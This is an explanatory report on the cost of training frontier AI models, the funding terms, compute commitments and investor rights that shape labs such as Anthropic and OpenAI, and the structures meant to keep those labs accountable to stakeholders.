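# Funding and verifiable accountability at frontier AI developers

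## What frontier AI costs and what accountability requires

A frontier AI developer, or lab, is a company or institute that builds general-purpose AI systems that perform at or near the current best level. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power and money behind AI, named five labs as leading in computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI). Google and Meta can pay for their labs largely from the profits of their other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent company and raise money from investors and from the firms that sell them chips and data-centre capacity.

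People who supply money on this scale usually ask for a share of the profits and often for a say in decisions. Frontier AI systems also affect many people who have supplied no money and have no say. The subject of funding and accountability therefore includes the terms of funding, the legal structures founders have devised to keep a developer answerable to people who own no part of it, and how outsiders can check whether a developer has kept its promises.

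### The cost of a training run

Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the data, which takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that if every person on Earth did one calculation a second, training a frontier model would take about 400 million years. Developers spread the work over very large numbers of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The industry calls the chips, data centres and processing time together "compute".

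An outsider can estimate the compute cost of a run from four numbers: the operations the run needs, the peak speed of the chip, the fraction of that peak which the chip sustains in practice (its utilisation), and the price of one chip for one hour. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, combine the four like this:

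$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

A hypothetical training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations on Nvidia's H800 chips would cost about $45 million at a utilisation of 0.25 and a price of $2.00 per chip-hour. Both values fall within the ranges Denain and Wu assume, which are 0.15 to 0.35 for utilisation in the main phase of training and $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for price. The H800 has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so at a utilisation of 0.25 one chip performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour. The run therefore needs about 22.5 million chip-hours, which a cluster of 20,000 chips would supply in about 47 days.

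That figure is uncertain. The same run costs $24 million at the lowest price and best utilisation in Denain and Wu's ranges, and $112 million at the highest price and worst utilisation. These figures all assume the number of operations is known exactly, but developers seldom publish it.

Epoch AI used the same kind of arithmetic for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It estimated that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $490 million at a rent of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. Epoch also calculated the cost from electricity and wear on purchased chips, and again got $490 million. The match supports the prices Epoch used, but it doesn't check the number of chip-hours, which is the same in both calculations. Epoch inferred that number from public statements by xAI that it calls vague.

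### How the estimates have moved

The standard historical account is *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). It covers 41 models released from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute at release, and where possible estimates the cost of the final training run in two ways. The simpler method multiplies chip-hours by the cloud rental price at the time. The paper's preferred method amortises the hardware. It starts with the purchase price of the chips, servers and network, charges the run only for the value they lose while the run is using them, and adds the cost of electricity. It assumes that a chip keeps about 72% of its value after one year.

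The amortised cost of a frontier training run grew 2.4 times a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on cloud rental prices grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5 times a year, but were about twice as high on average, so anyone quoting a model's cost should name the method. The most expensive run in the sample was OpenAI's GPT-4, at $40 million. Cottier and colleagues also estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy.

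The gap between $40 million and $800 million greatly affects who can fund a lab. A very rich donor could give $40 million. But the run costs that little only for someone who already owns the machines and has other work for them afterwards, or who can find an owner willing to rent them.

Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Costs seem to have grown a little more slowly since then. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg tracks the most expensive model in Epoch's database up to July 2026 and puts its cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars. That is roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, or about a doubling each year. But the database has cost estimates for only some models, and a lab could already have done a billion-dollar training run whose cost outsiders can't estimate.

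### What the final run leaves out

Before the final training run for a named model, a developer pays for smaller-scale experiments, synthetic training data, and models it never releases. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the amortised hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development was $90 million, more than twice the cost of the final run. For four models, they also found that researchers and engineers accounted for 29% to 49% of development cost, including their equity. They did not count the cost of data-centre buildings or of acquiring training data.

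Better evidence became available in January 2026, when two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and had to publish what they spent on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu compared those disclosures with an earlier Epoch estimate for OpenAI. The last column below shows the results of multiplying their figures.

| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs, in dollars |
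|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

Three companies are a small sample, and MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model whose training cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model's family, the share falls to about 12%. Still, at all three companies, most of the research compute went to something other than the models they released. Staff cost less than compute at Z.ai, which spent $183 million on research compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of 2025, according to Epoch AI's tally of its accounts.

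Final training runs still cost millions of dollars. A smaller developer spends tens of millions on the final runs for all the models it releases in a year, and a single run at the frontier costs hundreds of millions. The few million dollars that the Chinese lab DeepSeek reported for its V3 model also referred to a final run. The yearly budget of a leading lab has been in the billions for some time. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. *The finances of AI*, Epoch AI's running list of its estimates, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It also puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion.

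Part of this money goes on serving users, a cost that rises with the number of customers and that their payments can cover. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that only $2.38 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. Developers have to pay for research and training with the revenue left over or with outside funding. The largest labs now plan infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes these sums as well beyond the labs' current profits and possibly beyond what they can raise on their own.

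### Some company law

Most outside money reaches a lab through the ordinary machinery of a company, and five terms from that machinery recur constantly.

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It normally gives its holder part of any profits the company pays out and a vote on certain questions. A company can issue several classes of share, so that one investor is entitled to a large part of the profits but few of the votes, or the reverse.

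The board of directors is the small group with legal authority over the company, and it appoints and dismisses the chief executive. Shareholders usually elect the directors, so whoever can elect a majority of them effectively controls the company.

A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act loyally and with care on behalf of someone else. Directors of an ordinary American company owe it to the company and its shareholders, and courts allow them wide discretion in how they meet it.

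A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gives its purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI".

An audit is an independent check of whether a company's statements agree with its records and meet a standard. Listed companies undergo financial audits every year, but AI safety audits are new. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a review in which outside experts see confidential material, verify a developer's safety and security claims, and judge its practices against relevant standards.

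### Accountability in five questions

Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another, who can obtain the facts and impose a consequence. Whether a developer is accountable thus depends on who must answer, to whom, for what, on what evidence, and with what consequence. If any of these is missing, the developer can escape accountability altogether. For example, a lab that declares itself accountable to humanity has named nobody who can demand an explanation. Even when a lab publishes a long safety report, readers may have no way to tell whether it is true.

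Identifying who is accountable also takes some care. In a large corporate group, the directors who can be sued or voted out may sit on the parent company's board, well removed from the people who decide when a model is ready.

Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, then skips the test to meet a launch date. Stakeholders, meaning everyone the developer's conduct materially affects whether or not they own shares, would view this lapse in quite different ways.

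Shareholders have the strongest formal position. The directors owe them a duty, they receive accounts, and they can vote, sue or sell. But they can call the directors to account for lost value, so a skipped test concerns them as shareholders mainly if it ends up costing the company money. The evidence they receive is also mainly financial. Before its listing, Anthropic published a prospectus, as companies must before selling shares to the public (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*). The prospectus gives the compute bill in detail, but Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split of compute between training, research and serving customers. Investors can therefore learn little from the prospectus about whether safety work gets its share.

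Employees are in nearly the opposite situation. An engineer on the release team may know within hours that nobody ran the test. But managers do not usually answer to their staff, and employees usually cannot impose a consequence on the company without suffering one first. They can object, resign or speak out, at some risk to their careers, and those who hold shares could also lose money from the scandal.

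Customers can stop paying, and a large one can write conditions into its contract, but they lack the evidence to know when to act. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether a developer softened or withheld bad results. A customer's contract also tends to cover the service it buys, not harm the same model does to third parties.

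Governments can impose the heaviest consequences, including fines and bans, but they need a law to do so. Where testing is voluntary, a company that skips a test breaks no rule that the government could hold it accountable for. Without a legal power to demand documents, officials depend on what the company chooses to show them, and many governments also lack the technical staff to interpret it.

Members of the affected public, such as patients of a hospital taken offline by an attack that the model made easier, may never have used the product. Directors ordinarily owe them no duty, and they have no access to the test records. Their remedies, such as a lawsuit after the harm or a vote at the next election, are slow and hard to use without those records. They usually lack three of the five requirements: "to whom", evidence and consequence. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that outsiders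 in general bear the risks of outcomes they have little ability to scrutinise or contest.

An investor who puts in billions can make a board seat or regular information a condition of the investment, while a patient has nothing comparable to withhold. Everyone else has to rely on other groups to fill the gaps in accountability. Whistleblower laws can help employees get evidence to governments that can act on it. Public benefit corporation status widens what directors must consider, but does not by itself give the people affected a right to enforce anything. An audit can provide evidence to customers and the public without exposing trade secrets, if the auditor is free to investigate and report. At present that freedom is limited. Brundage and colleagues write that when developers give outside assessors access to confidential information, they typically do so under one-off contracts whose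 terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

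## How funding terms give investors and suppliers influence

A funder's influence over a lab depends mostly on the contract. If two companies each invested $10 billion, one might get a board seat and the other non-voting shares. Labs and investors usually keep these contracts private, but two sets of documents show some of the terms.

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, ordered five companies to hand over documents about three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Reported investments in the three totaled about $24 billion. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what its staff found. The staff removed or disguised confidential details, so the report often states that "at least one" partnership contained a term without identifying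 the partnership.

The other is Anthropic's prospectus, known as an S-1 after the US Securities and Exchange Commission form. Anthropic published it in October 2026 and listed its shares on 19 November.

### Votes, board seats and observers

An investor with a majority of the votes could, through the board, remove a chief executive who kept delaying a profitable model or one who kept releasing dangerous ones. A single director can't do this alone, but sees plans early and can argue against a delay before the company has settled on it. A director who also serves the investor has to consider both companies' interests. Reid Hoffman, for example, sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for more than three years.

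Anthropic did not give these powers to its largest outside investors. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* puts Amazon's stake after the listing at 14.7% and Google's at 13.7%, all in non-voting Class N shares. These become ordinary voting shares only when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Amazon also has no board seat or observer, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports. The contracts cap ownership at 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google. It is unclear how Amazon's 14.7% stake fits with its 12% cap, but the cap presumably uses a different count of shares.

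Amazon therefore cannot vote for a faster release. But it still gains or loses about $1.9 billion for every dollar Anthropic's share price moves, so it has reason to use any other influence it has.

A board observer attends meetings and reads the board papers but has no vote. Microsoft had an observer at OpenAI until July 2024, when a spokesperson said Microsoft would keep receiving information. FTC staff also found that at least one partnership let the cloud provider's executives consult with or advise the lab, and that at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. If a lab has to tell its partner before holding back a finished model, the partner can object or offer something in exchange before anyone outside knows the lab is considering it. The FTC could not say how much difference these rights make in practice, and noted that partners had used them to varying degrees.

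Some partners also received the lab's customer counts and weekly revenue trends, and access to its technology. A partner that could carry on without the lab has much less to lose from a dispute than the lab does. In November 2023, Microsoft was offering jobs to OpenAI's staff during a boardroom crisis at the lab. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had all the rights, people, computing power and data it needed to carry on if OpenAI disappeared.

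### Vetoes and release terms

Investors in private companies can often veto a short list of decisions, such as selling the company or issuing new shares that rank above theirs. These vetoes seldom cover product decisions directly, but they can still affect safety. A lab that delays a product may need to raise money to replace the lost sales, and an investor who can block the fundraising can ask for something in return for consent. Investors can gain similar influence by attaching conditions to their own money, as SoftBank did in 2025 when it made part of its investment in OpenAI depend on a corporate restructuring.

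According to the FTC report, at least one partnership directly restricted the lab's releases by requiring the models on its partner's cloud to match those on the lab's own API, the interface through which customers' software uses a model. The lab could not launch a new model on its own service first or keep a substantially better one there. One cloud provider called simultaneous availability its "core ask".

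Such a term limits how a lab can release a model, though it does not force the lab to release one. A cautious lab might want to start with its own customers, whose use it can watch closely and cut off, and open other channels a few weeks later. Under a parity term, it would have to open the partner's channel on the same day or hold the model back from everyone. Its choice would probably depend on how badly it needed the revenue.

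### Money in stages and convertible notes

Investors often pay in instalments, each tied to a target. Amazon, for example, has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity. Anthropic must keep building data centres to meet those targets, so the terms reward expansion even if it stops releasing models.

Amazon may invest another $20 billion, which Fortune (2026) describes as a commitment and NDTV Profit calls an option. If it is an option, Amazon can wait to see how Anthropic behaves before paying.

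Amazon and Google provided much of their earlier money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, usually at a price or discount agreed in advance. Until the notes convert, the lender has a debt claim, which ranks ahead of shareholders if the company fails. Infobae reports conversion prices of about $2.09 and $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment. At the listing price of $83, a $1 million note with the lower conversion price would convert into shares worth nearly $40 million. Noteholders therefore have almost the same interest in a rising share price as shareholders do, even though the notes are legally debt.

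About $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss that Anthropic reported in the first half of 2026 was an accounting charge on the notes, which involved no cash payment. The notes Anthropic owed became more valuable as the company did, and accountants record a larger debt as a loss.

Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips and supplies them to Anthropic, has the terms most closely tied to sales. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, which relays reporting by Fortune, describes a March 2026 deal under which Anthropic may cover some of its lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion in convertible notes to Broadcom. The notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, and Broadcom may convert the notes to shares at 85% of the market price, so $85 of debt buys $100 of shares.

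On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would cost Anthropic about $1.7 billion a year. The rate would apply if Anthropic lost sales, even if it lost them because it held back a model it thought unsafe. Anthropic could pay this from its current cash, but a smaller lab with similar terms might release the model instead.

Anthropic's access to about 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity through Broadcom also depends on its continued commercial performance, according to a Broadcom filing summarised in Particle.news' *Broadcom Seals 2031 Google TPU Deal as Anthropic Secures 3.5GW From 2027*. Building that much capacity would cost about $133 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, so losing access would hurt Anthropic far more than a higher interest rate would.

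### Debt

Ordinary lenders receive interest and repayment but no share of the profits from a successful model, so they might favour caution. But they also need regular payments, which a lab makes from its sales revenue. A lab that misses payments can lose the assets securing the loan, which may be the chips it runs on.

In October 2026 Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion for a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. About $43.5 billion of this is senior debt, which the company must repay before the rest, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). Broadcom has agreed to pay the difference if Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, up to a maximum of about $43 billion. With $50 billion outstanding,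 the guaranteed level would be $36.25 billion, so if the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $16.25 billion.

Broadcom's guarantee gives lenders less reason to worry about Anthropic's plans, but Broadcom will lose heavily if Anthropic's revenue falls short. Broadcom also controls part of the supply of chips that Anthropic will want next. Its views on a long delay can therefore carry weight even without a board seat.

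Anthropic also has bonds rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi, AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. Bondholders have no say over products, but they will charge higher interest on the next loan if they expect revenue to fall.

### Compute commitments

A compute commitment is a contract to pay for processing capacity in future years, often whether or not the lab uses it. In the partnerships the FTC studied, labs had to spend a large part of the cloud provider's investment on that provider's services. FTC staff call this circular spending. It lowers the investor's risk, because much of the money comes back as revenue. One provider also noted internally that it could resell the capacity or use it itself if its partner couldn't pay.

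At least one of the companies has said publicly that separate teams handled the investment and the cloud deal, but the internal documents suggest that several companies regarded the two as linked. One cloud provider listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership.

Anthropic's commitments now far exceed any in the FTC report. The table takes the SpaceXAI terms from Hindustan Times, which used the published S-1, and the other figures from CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, which carries a Reuters report on an earlier draft. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) says Anthropic can cancel the SpaceXAI deal from 2027.

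| Supplier | Commitment | When Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | about $161 billion | only after a default |
| Google | at least $111 billion to July 2033 | must pay any shortfall in use |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion to April 2036 | only after a material breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | $31 billion to May 2033 | only after a material breach by Microsoft |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion into 2029 | on 90 days' notice, from 2027 |

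The first four add up to about $414 billion, 80% of the $518 billion total in the earlier draft. This matches Anthropic's statement in that draft that about 80% was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

Larger totals have appeared since. Muppidi and Hirsch report a *New York Times* tally of up to $807 billion, which includes contracts that Anthropic can cancel. The Tech Portal reports that the amended S-1 of November lists $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. These figures count different things, so the gap between them does not show how much Anthropic signed up for in the meantime.

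These contracts can affect safety even if suppliers never mention it. If Anthropic delays a model by three months, it still owes Google and Amazon the same amount, but it loses sales that would have helped to pay them. A lab that rents capacity by the hour can cut its bill when it slows down, but Anthropic mostly can't. The exception is its contract with SpaceXAI, where full capacity costs about $3.1 billion a month.

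Suppliers can also decline to sell a developer more computing capacity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor and have not been willing to supply all the capacity it needs, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. Anthropic told investors that these companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. A shortage could slow a dangerous project, but safety research needs the same chips, and managers may cut that research before they turn away paying customers.

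### Concentrated customers

Five customers provided roughly $8.3 billion, about 25% of Anthropic's revenue, in the first nine months of 2026, according to Muppidi and Hirsch. Many customers have no long-term contract and can leave at any time. A customer of that size can ask for earlier access to a model or fewer restrictions on its use, and the lab knows it might lose that customer's revenue if it refuses.

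Cloud providers can also have influence because they sell a developer's models. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through its relationships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Much of that money came from businesses that use Claude, Anthropic's model, through a cloud service, rather than from the three companies themselves. But each of the three also sells rival models and could promote those instead.

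Anthropic has kept safety restrictions that a large and powerful customer, the US Department of Defense, wanted it to drop. It refused to remove certain guardrails, citing possible use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic IPO Preview*, from the investment site AllMind, lists a federal court ruling of 27 August 2026 that the label was unlawful retaliation, but it gives only a line on the case.

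### Employees' own equity

Labs pay their staff partly in shares. This helps them keep researchers whom any rival would hire, but it also means that the people best placed to notice a skipped test will often lose money if they stop a launch. Even someone who is sincerely unsure whether a model is safe enough may find the case for releasing it more convincing when they would profit from the release.

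The effect is probably strongest around a listing, when shareholders can turn their shares into cash. Most existing Anthropic shareholders had to wait up to 180 days before selling, and founders and other large holders up to 365. Other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. During those months, an announcement that lowered the share price would also have reduced the wealth of nearly everyone who could have made it.

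Employees who sell their shares or give them away have less to gain from a high share price. Some Anthropic employees have pledged shares to charity, though a charity waiting for the gift also benefits from a high price. Employees can also put pressure on investors, who have a financial reason to listen if enough researchers threaten to resign over an unsafe release.

### How long could Anthropic afford to release nothing?

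Anthropic has spent little of the money it has raised, which may give it room to resist the many pressures to sell. By the end of June 2026, it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. On 30 September, it held $131.8 billion.

The listing then brought in much more, a total of $107.3 billion. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling about 980 million shares at $83 each, and $26 billion in a private placement to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC.

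Suppose Anthropic took all its models off the market and released nothing new. Of its $895.4 billion in commitments, $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months. If we round the new money down to $105 billion to allow for fees, then

$$\frac{131.8 + 105}{69.8} \approx 3.4 \text{ years}$$

This is an upper bound for a company with no sales. It leaves out the pay of about 5,300 staff and other running costs outside the commitments. It also assumes that the bill stays at $69.8 billion a year, although Anthropic has ordered capacity that it hasn't yet received. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. If Anthropic paid $69.8 billion in the first year and $103 billion a year after that, the money would last about 2.6 years. Cancelling the SpaceXAI deal would save up to $37 billion a year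 and make the money last somewhat longer. But a company with no revenue would have trouble borrowing, and would lose the funding and chips that depend on its sales.

A far less drastic option would be for Anthropic to keep selling its existing models while holding back new ones. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, and its operating loss was only $567 million. At that rate, it could hold back new models for a long time if its customers stayed. Mowshowitz attributes a slowdown in the third quarter partly to weaker models relative to OpenAI's, but revenue still grew by 47% from the previous quarter. A delay of a few months would therefore not threaten Anthropic's survival. If it fell a year behind its rivals, however, it might lose many of the customers whose payments it needs to cover larger future bills.

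### Amoral drift

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales describe one way that a company can lose its principles even when most of its owners share them, which they call amoral drift. They assume that shareholders care to some extent about harm to other people, at least when they feel responsible for it.

In a hypothetical takeover, a bidder offers $105 a share for a company trading at $100, because it plans to run the company in a way that makes more money and does more damage. Most shareholders would give up the extra $5 a share to prevent the damage if they could decide the outcome. But each owns a tiny fraction of the shares, so one person's refusal to sell will almost certainly not stop the takeover and will cost that person $5 a share. They therefore sell, and the bidder wins control even though it would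 have lost a vote on the plan.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* note, applied the idea to AI companies. It argued that commercial pressure could get around the unusual structures OpenAI and Anthropic had adopted to protect their missions from the pursuit of profit.

A hostile bidder could not take control of Anthropic, because the founders hold 50.1% of the votes. This rules out the mechanism in Hart and Zingales's example, but the company could still drift away from caution in other ways. Each time a lab raises money, investors who would accept lower returns for more caution compete with investors who wouldn't, and those who wouldn't can usually offer better terms. A cautious investor who declines to invest changes little, because someone else will buy the shares.

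Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, in a message that *WIRED* published in July 2025. Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money the year before on national security grounds. Amodei acknowledged that the new plan would probably enrich dictators and said he was not thrilled about it, but he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He thought the Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that money.

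Amodei wanted purely financial investment, with no control for the investors. He saw that investors might still have some soft power, because a lab wants to stay on good terms with anyone who may put money into its next round. He decided to take what money Anthropic could get without concessions and to refuse if investors asked for more. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's funding round that September.

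The memo is good evidence that the need for capital changed whose money Anthropic would take. It is much weaker evidence about whether capital has changed how Anthropic handles dangerous models. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as a sign that it has. In his view, Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and says it will slow down only if the whole industry does. But lawyers and bankers help write a prospectus, and its purpose is to sell shares, so it may be a poor guide to what the company would do in a crisis.

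Anthropic's behaviour in 2026 is partial evidence to the contrary. It refused the Defense Department, and in June it suspended access to two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks while it reworked their safeguards. Both decisions put revenue at risk, though the suspension was short.

A fair test of amoral drift would compare the timing of safety decisions with that of financial deadlines. If a lab tended to shorten its testing just before a revenue condition fell due, that would be strong evidence of drift. Outsiders can't run this test because labs don't publish enough detail about when and why they make internal safety decisions. It would also be hard to distinguish a lab that dropped a safeguard under financial pressure from one that had concluded the safeguard was useless. For now, the contracts show that delay is expensive, but not that the expense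 has decided any particular case.

### The case that investors make labs safer

There are two serious arguments that outside capital does more good than harm.

A rich lab can more easily refuse demands from its customers and investors. Anthropic earned more than $1 billion in interest in the first half of 2026, so it could lose a large customer and still pay its staff. A stock market listing also brings in many small investors, none of whom can threaten to withhold the next $10 billion. Anthropic says that money from the listing could give it more freedom to choose its equipment and sources of funding.

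This is convincing for any single funder. Amazon was indispensable to Anthropic in 2023 and is less so now. But the company has used its growing credit to take on larger commitments, which come to nearly four times its cash even with the new money from the listing and private placement, so it now depends more on rapid growth. It also still relies on its suppliers for funding. They bought about a quarter of the new shares.

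The second argument is that a catastrophe caused by AI would damage the other holdings of investors who own a little of everything, such as pension funds. Take a fund with 2% of its money in an AI lab and 98% in other companies. A reckless release that raised the lab's value by 10% would add 0.2% to the fund. A 1% chance that the release caused a disaster and cut the value of everything else by 20% would cost the fund about the same on average. If the chance of disaster were any higher, the fund should want the lab to wait, purely for the sake of the fund's returns.

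Amazon and Google have some of this interest too. At the top of the expected price range, their Anthropic shares equalled about 5% and 4% of their own market values, so each has a large business outside Anthropic that a disaster could harm. But both also report gains on Anthropic in their quarterly results. Amazon booked a gain of $16.8 billion before tax in the first quarter of 2026, a more immediate concern for its managers than a small chance of catastrophe.

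The argument also holds only if investors notice the risk and can act on it. A fund that thinks a rival will release an equally dangerous model next month gains little by holding one lab back, unless it can restrain the rival as well. Market prices offer no guidance on the worst outcomes. Mowshowitz points out that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically, so no investor can profit by pricing that risk correctly. A pension fund that did want Anthropic to slow down could not outvote the founders, whose wealth is presumably far less diversified.

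## Nonprofit control at OpenAI

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and their co-founders set up OpenAI in Delaware in December 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no owners and must use its assets for a stated purpose. OpenAI now gives that purpose as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

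OpenAI's nonprofit still formally controls the company. But as OpenAI needed more money, the nonprofit gave investors a share of the profits and later some of its control. In 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the largest of these changes on the condition that the nonprofit keep certain powers over safety.

### From donations to capped profits

OpenAI's founders announced in 2015 that donors had committed $1 billion. OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million, including less than $45 million from Musk. That $130 million would have bought about a sixth of the hardware OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

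In its 2016 application to the US tax authority, OpenAI said that it did not plan to develop commercial products or enter joint ventures with for-profit companies, and that it intended to make its research freely available (*Nonprofit OpenAI’s growth raises questions about charitable compliance*, an Associated Press report carried by TRT World). These statements of intent did little to bind OpenAI. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told the AP that a charity must report changes to its plans on its tax returns, and that OpenAI had done so.

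In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary. Investors could buy a right to part of its profits, but the nonprofit's board ran the subsidiary, and only a minority of the directors could hold a financial stake in it. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and said later investors would get lower caps. Returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

An investor who put in $10 million under a 100-fold cap could receive at most $1 billion:

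| Profits earned by the $10 million stake | To the investor, with the cap | To the nonprofit, with the cap | To the investor, without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500 million | nothing | $500 million |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing | $1 billion |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion | $5 billion |
| $50 billion | $1 billion | $49 billion | $50 billion |

The cap costs the investor nothing unless the company does extraordinarily well. In 2025 OpenAI removed the caps and gave the nonprofit 26% of the company's shares. Whether that was a good exchange depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. If *V* is the total payout and *C* is the sum of everyone's caps, the nonprofit would have received about *V* − *C* under the old arrangement once *V* exceeded *C*. (This ignores a small stake it also held, which press reports put at about 2%.) It now gets 0.26*V*, as long as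 OpenAI issues no more shares. The old arrangement pays the nonprofit more when

$$V - C > 0.26V, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad V > \frac{C}{0.74} \approx 1.35\,C$$

If OpenAI pays out less than this, the nonprofit is better off with shares. If it pays out ten times the sum of the caps, the nonprofit gets 26% of the total instead of the 90% it would have received under the caps. The caps existed for that kind of outcome, in which AI makes one company enormously rich. OpenAI has never published the details of the caps, so outsiders can't calculate *C*. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* reports a 100-fold limit, which would put Microsoft's cap on its first $1 billion alone at $100 billion.

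Most of OpenAI's activity soon moved into the subsidiary. The nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor who studies nonprofits, cautioned that tax forms are a poor way to judge whether OpenAI was pursuing its mission, since the product was supposed to serve humanity.

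### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision, and the other two were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft had invested billions but had no seat on the board, and learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

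Nobody seriously disputed the board's legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but within five days the board had agreed to take him back. More than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. The threat was credible because Microsoft was ready to hire these employees and could continue OpenAI's work itself.

Many employees also stood to lose money. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. The dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after Altman returned. Many employees also trusted Altman, and the board had barely explained its decision, so money was probably not the only reason they signed.

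Investors' legal rights gave them less power than employees had in practice. Some investors explored suing the board, but the subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit and advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

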